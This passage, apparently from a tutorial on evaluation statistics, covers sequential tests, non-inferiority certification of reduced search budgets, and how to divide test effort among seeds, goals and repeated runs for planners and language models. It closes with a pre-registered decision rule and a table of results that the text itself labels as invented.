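Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets using only earlier results. We declare A better when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate. $X$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit. If A is no better than B, each bet is fair or worse, so the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts.

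When the scores are successes and failures, only discordant pairs change $X$. With $\xi=0.5$, a win for A multiplies $X$ by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight straight wins are enough to stop. To detect a lead in either direction, the experimenter runs one such test for each system and raises both thresholds to 40. In the running example, where A wins 13% of goals and loses 7%, this two-sided test takes a little over 400 shared goals on average with the best choice of $\xi$. A fixed test with 80% power takes 430, so the sequential test saves little. If A instead won 35% of goals and lost 5%, the sequential test would stop after about 30.

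Giving partial credit can further reduce the number of trials needed. On five simulated robot tasks, N-SCORE used 598 trials by scoring completed subtasks, while STEP used 1,280 by recording only success or failure, compared with 2,000 in the fixed plan. But partial credit changes what the experimenter measures, because a system that completes more subtasks might still finish the whole task less often.

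To compare more than two systems, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same evidence value for every pair. Each pair starts with a share of the overall error allowance. Once a pair is settled, its share passes to the undecided pairs, and further trials go mainly to the systems in those pairs. In the paper's experiments, this took up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods with the same guarantee.

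Stopping early based on episode results still limits the conclusion to the checkpoints tested. Treating each pair of training runs as one trial would remove this limit, but it would take far too many runs. Because $\xi$ can't exceed 1, a 6-point lead in success rate multiplies the evidence by at most 1.06 per seed, so the evidence needs at least 52 seeds to reach 20. The 8,000-episode design therefore fixes the number of seeds in advance.

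### Showing that less search is enough

Sometimes the experimenter wants to show that a smaller budget is good enough, not that one method is better. A non-significant difference does not show this, because a small study can miss a large drop in performance. A non-inferiority test starts from a stated margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable. The smaller budget passes if a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for its drop in performance lies below the margin.

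A comparison needs more goals when the margin is smaller. If two budgets are equally good on average but their outcomes differ on a fifth of the goals, a study needs about 500 goals to have 80% power to show that the smaller budget loses at most 5 points, and about 3,100 to show that it loses at most 2.

Li and colleagues use a procedure called Paired Sequential Budget Certification to look for a smaller budget that is sufficient in place of full planning, which scores 9,000 sequences per decision. The procedure uses a margin of 2 points and at most 100 episodes.

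1. Start with the smallest budget, such as 300 sequences, and run it on ten episodes that full planning also attempts.
2. Count the episodes that the smaller budget rescued (only it succeeded), those it broke (only full planning succeeded) and those with the same outcome.
3. Compute the probability that the true loss is at most 2 points.
4. Accept the budget if this probability is at least 0.95, and reject it if the probability is 0.05 or less. Otherwise continue to 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes, checking at each.
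5. If the budget is rejected, or still undecided after 100 episodes, move to the next larger one. If none passes, keep full planning.
6. Test the accepted budget on new episodes without changing it again.

Step 3 is Bayesian, meaning that it combines a prior distribution with the data. With $R$ rescued, $K$ broken and $U$ unchanged episodes, the true proportions follow

$$(p_R,p_K,p_U)\sim\text{Dirichlet}\big(R+\tfrac12,\;K+\tfrac12,\;U+\tfrac12\big),$$

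where the Dirichlet is a standard distribution over proportions that add up to 1. The procedure draws 100,000 samples from it and records how often $p_K-p_R\le0.02$.

In one run, PRISM on Cube solved 85 of 100 episodes with full planning. The table shows four smaller budgets on the same episodes.

| Sequences | Success | Rescued | Broken | Probability that the loss is at most 2 points | Passes at 100 episodes |
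|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 10 | 12 | 0.503 | No |
| 600 | 92% | 13 | 6 | 0.981 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 89% | 12 | 8 | 0.911 | No |
| 2,400 | 91% | 10 | 4 | 0.984 | Yes |

The budget of 1,200 sequences scored 4 points higher than full planning but still failed, because the probability that its true loss was at most 2 points was 0.911, below the required 0.95. The two budgets had different outcomes in 20 episodes, which gives the 4-point gain a standard error of 4.5 points. A 2-point loss is only about 1.3 standard errors from that result, so the data don't rule out a larger loss. With that much disagreement, a budget has to beat full planning by more than 5 points to pass. A budget truly equal to full planning would do so at the 100-episode check only about one time in nine.

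The difference between success rates of 89% and 92% could easily be due to chance, so a failure is not evidence that 1,200 sequences are worse than 600.

The actual procedure rejected a budget of 300 sequences after 20 episodes and accepted 600 after 100, so it never tested the two larger budgets. It ran 120 episodes with reduced budgets, 40% fewer than the 200 needed to test both fully. If the 100 episodes of full planning are included, the reduction is 27%.

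However, the early decisions are unreliable. The rejected budget of 300 was undecided over all 100 episodes, with a probability of 0.503. On Push-T, the procedure accepted two budgets after 20 episodes, both with a probability of 0.956. Under the Dirichlet model, two rescued episodes and none broken out of 20 are enough to give that probability. Over all 100 episodes, Li and colleagues found that the probabilities fell to 0.510 and 0.799.

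Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.95 is not an error rate over all the budgets tried and looks taken. A budget that breaks 12% of episodes and rescues 8% truly loses 4 points, twice the margin, but would still qualify at the 20-episode look at least 4% of the time. The procedure may try many such budgets. Unlike STEP, it does not limit the total chance of a false alarm over all looks.

The results on new episodes are still encouraging. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full planning budget, and 14 of the 16 scored no more than 2 points below full planning. The largest loss was 6 points. Each combination was tested on 100 new episodes, which is too few to confirm a 2-point margin for any one of them.

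One result also supports the idea that extra search can do harm. INTACT, a planner that starts its search from actions proposed by a trained network, reached 85 of 100 new Reacher goals with full planning and all 100 with a thirtieth of the search. The two budgets therefore gave different outcomes in exactly 15 episodes, all in favour of the smaller search (p = 0.00006).

### More seeds, more goals or more repeats

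An experimenter with episodes or training runs to spare has to decide what to vary. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues showed why repeating runs that share some random choices is inefficient. If $k$ runs each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of runs can give more precision than five independent runs would.

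In experiments on five tasks, 100 repeats that randomised only the initial weights were at best about as good as two fully independent runs. Randomising everything except the tuning was as good as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

The 51-fold saving in compute mentioned earlier comes from tuning once and using the result for all the runs, but a lucky or unlucky search then affects every run. In the design above, repeating a 20-trial search for each of the five seeds would take about 100 training runs per method instead of 25. Most experimenters will have to tune once and state that they did.

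For test episodes, the choice is between new goals and repeats of the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. With $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, the variance of a score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems and $\mu_w$ the variance between runs of the same problem. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five about 80% of the time. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

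If a new problem costs $c_p$ and one run costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per problem is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}} .$$

In this study the first ratio was about 0.28, so five runs per problem were worthwhile only if adding a problem took as many resources as 88 runs. The models sampled their answers with little randomness, and repeated runs would be more useful with more randomness. In a simulator, where new goals take almost no effort to create, one attempt per goal is best, so the design above draws new goals for each seed. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves in general that distinct items give the most precise average for one model.

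With human judgements, the opposite choice can be better, because raters often disagree about the same item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared ways to split a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always used more than ten ratings per item. Measures that use the whole spread of opinions benefited most from additional raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had already found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

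These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues', because the best allocation depends on where the variation lies, which a small pilot can measure. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), about 80% of the variance came from differences between items, and repeating every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a pilot. When a language model does the grading, the grader can matter more than the items. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), adding a third judge made rankings more stable than doubling the number of items did.

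### A results table and its decision rule

Before running any test episodes, the experimenter writes down the main claim and what would count as support for it. In this example, the claim is that on far goals A wins with 300 sequences and B wins with 8,100. The claim is supported if A does better on all five seeds at the smaller budget and B does better on all five at the larger one. The other six slices are descriptive. A crashed episode counts as a failure for either method.

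If all five seeds agree in each slice, the reversal test gives a p-value of 0.031. The design uses five seeds because four would give 0.0625. Letting near goals support the claim as well would add a second way to get a false positive, and the false-positive rate could rise as high as 0.0625.

The rule is strict. If the true leads were 11 points in opposite directions, it would confirm the reversal only about 60% of the time, rising to nearly 90% with 15-point leads.

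The table below shows invented results from the full design. Each row covers five seeds with 100 goals per seed, and the interval is a t interval over the five leads.

| Goals | Sequences | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A / only B | A's lead under each seed (points) | Average lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 300 | 61.0% | 50.0% | 79 / 24 | 14, 9, 17, 11, 4 | +11.0 (4.9 to 17.1) |
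| Near | 900 | 74.0% | 69.0% | 60 / 35 | 8, 3, 10, 6, −2 | +5.0 (−0.8 to 10.8) |
| Near | 2,700 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 41 / 36 | 6, −1, 5, 2, −7 | +1.0 (−5.5 to 7.5) |
| Near | 8,100 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 33 / 35 | 3, −4, 5, −1, −5 | −0.4 (−5.8 to 5.0) |
| Far | 300 | 31.0% | 22.0% | 71 / 26 | 7, 12, 5, 15, 6 | +9.0 (3.7 to 14.3) |
| Far | 900 | 38.0% | 35.0% | 62 / 47 | 2, 8, −3, 9, −1 | +3.0 (−3.6 to 9.6) |
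| Far | 2,700 | 41.0% | 46.0% | 44 / 69 | −6, 1, −11, −2, −7 | −5.0 (−10.8 to 0.8) |
| Far | 8,100 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 34 / 89 | −12, −5, −18, −7, −13 | −11.0 (−17.4 to −4.6) |

The far-goal results support the main claim. A led under all five seeds with 300 sequences, and B led under all five with 8,100 (p = 0.031). The lead probably changes between 900 and 2,700 sequences, but neither A nor B clearly wins at either of those budgets. On near goals, A's advantage disappears with more search, but the data do not show that B overtakes A.

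A single average over the eight slices would show A ahead by 1.6 points and hide the reversal. Reporting the success rates separately also lets readers compare the systems using a different budget unit, such as time. If B takes three times as long to score each sequence, A at 8,100 sequences takes roughly as long as B at 2,700, and in that comparison B's lead on far goals shrinks from 11 points to 4.
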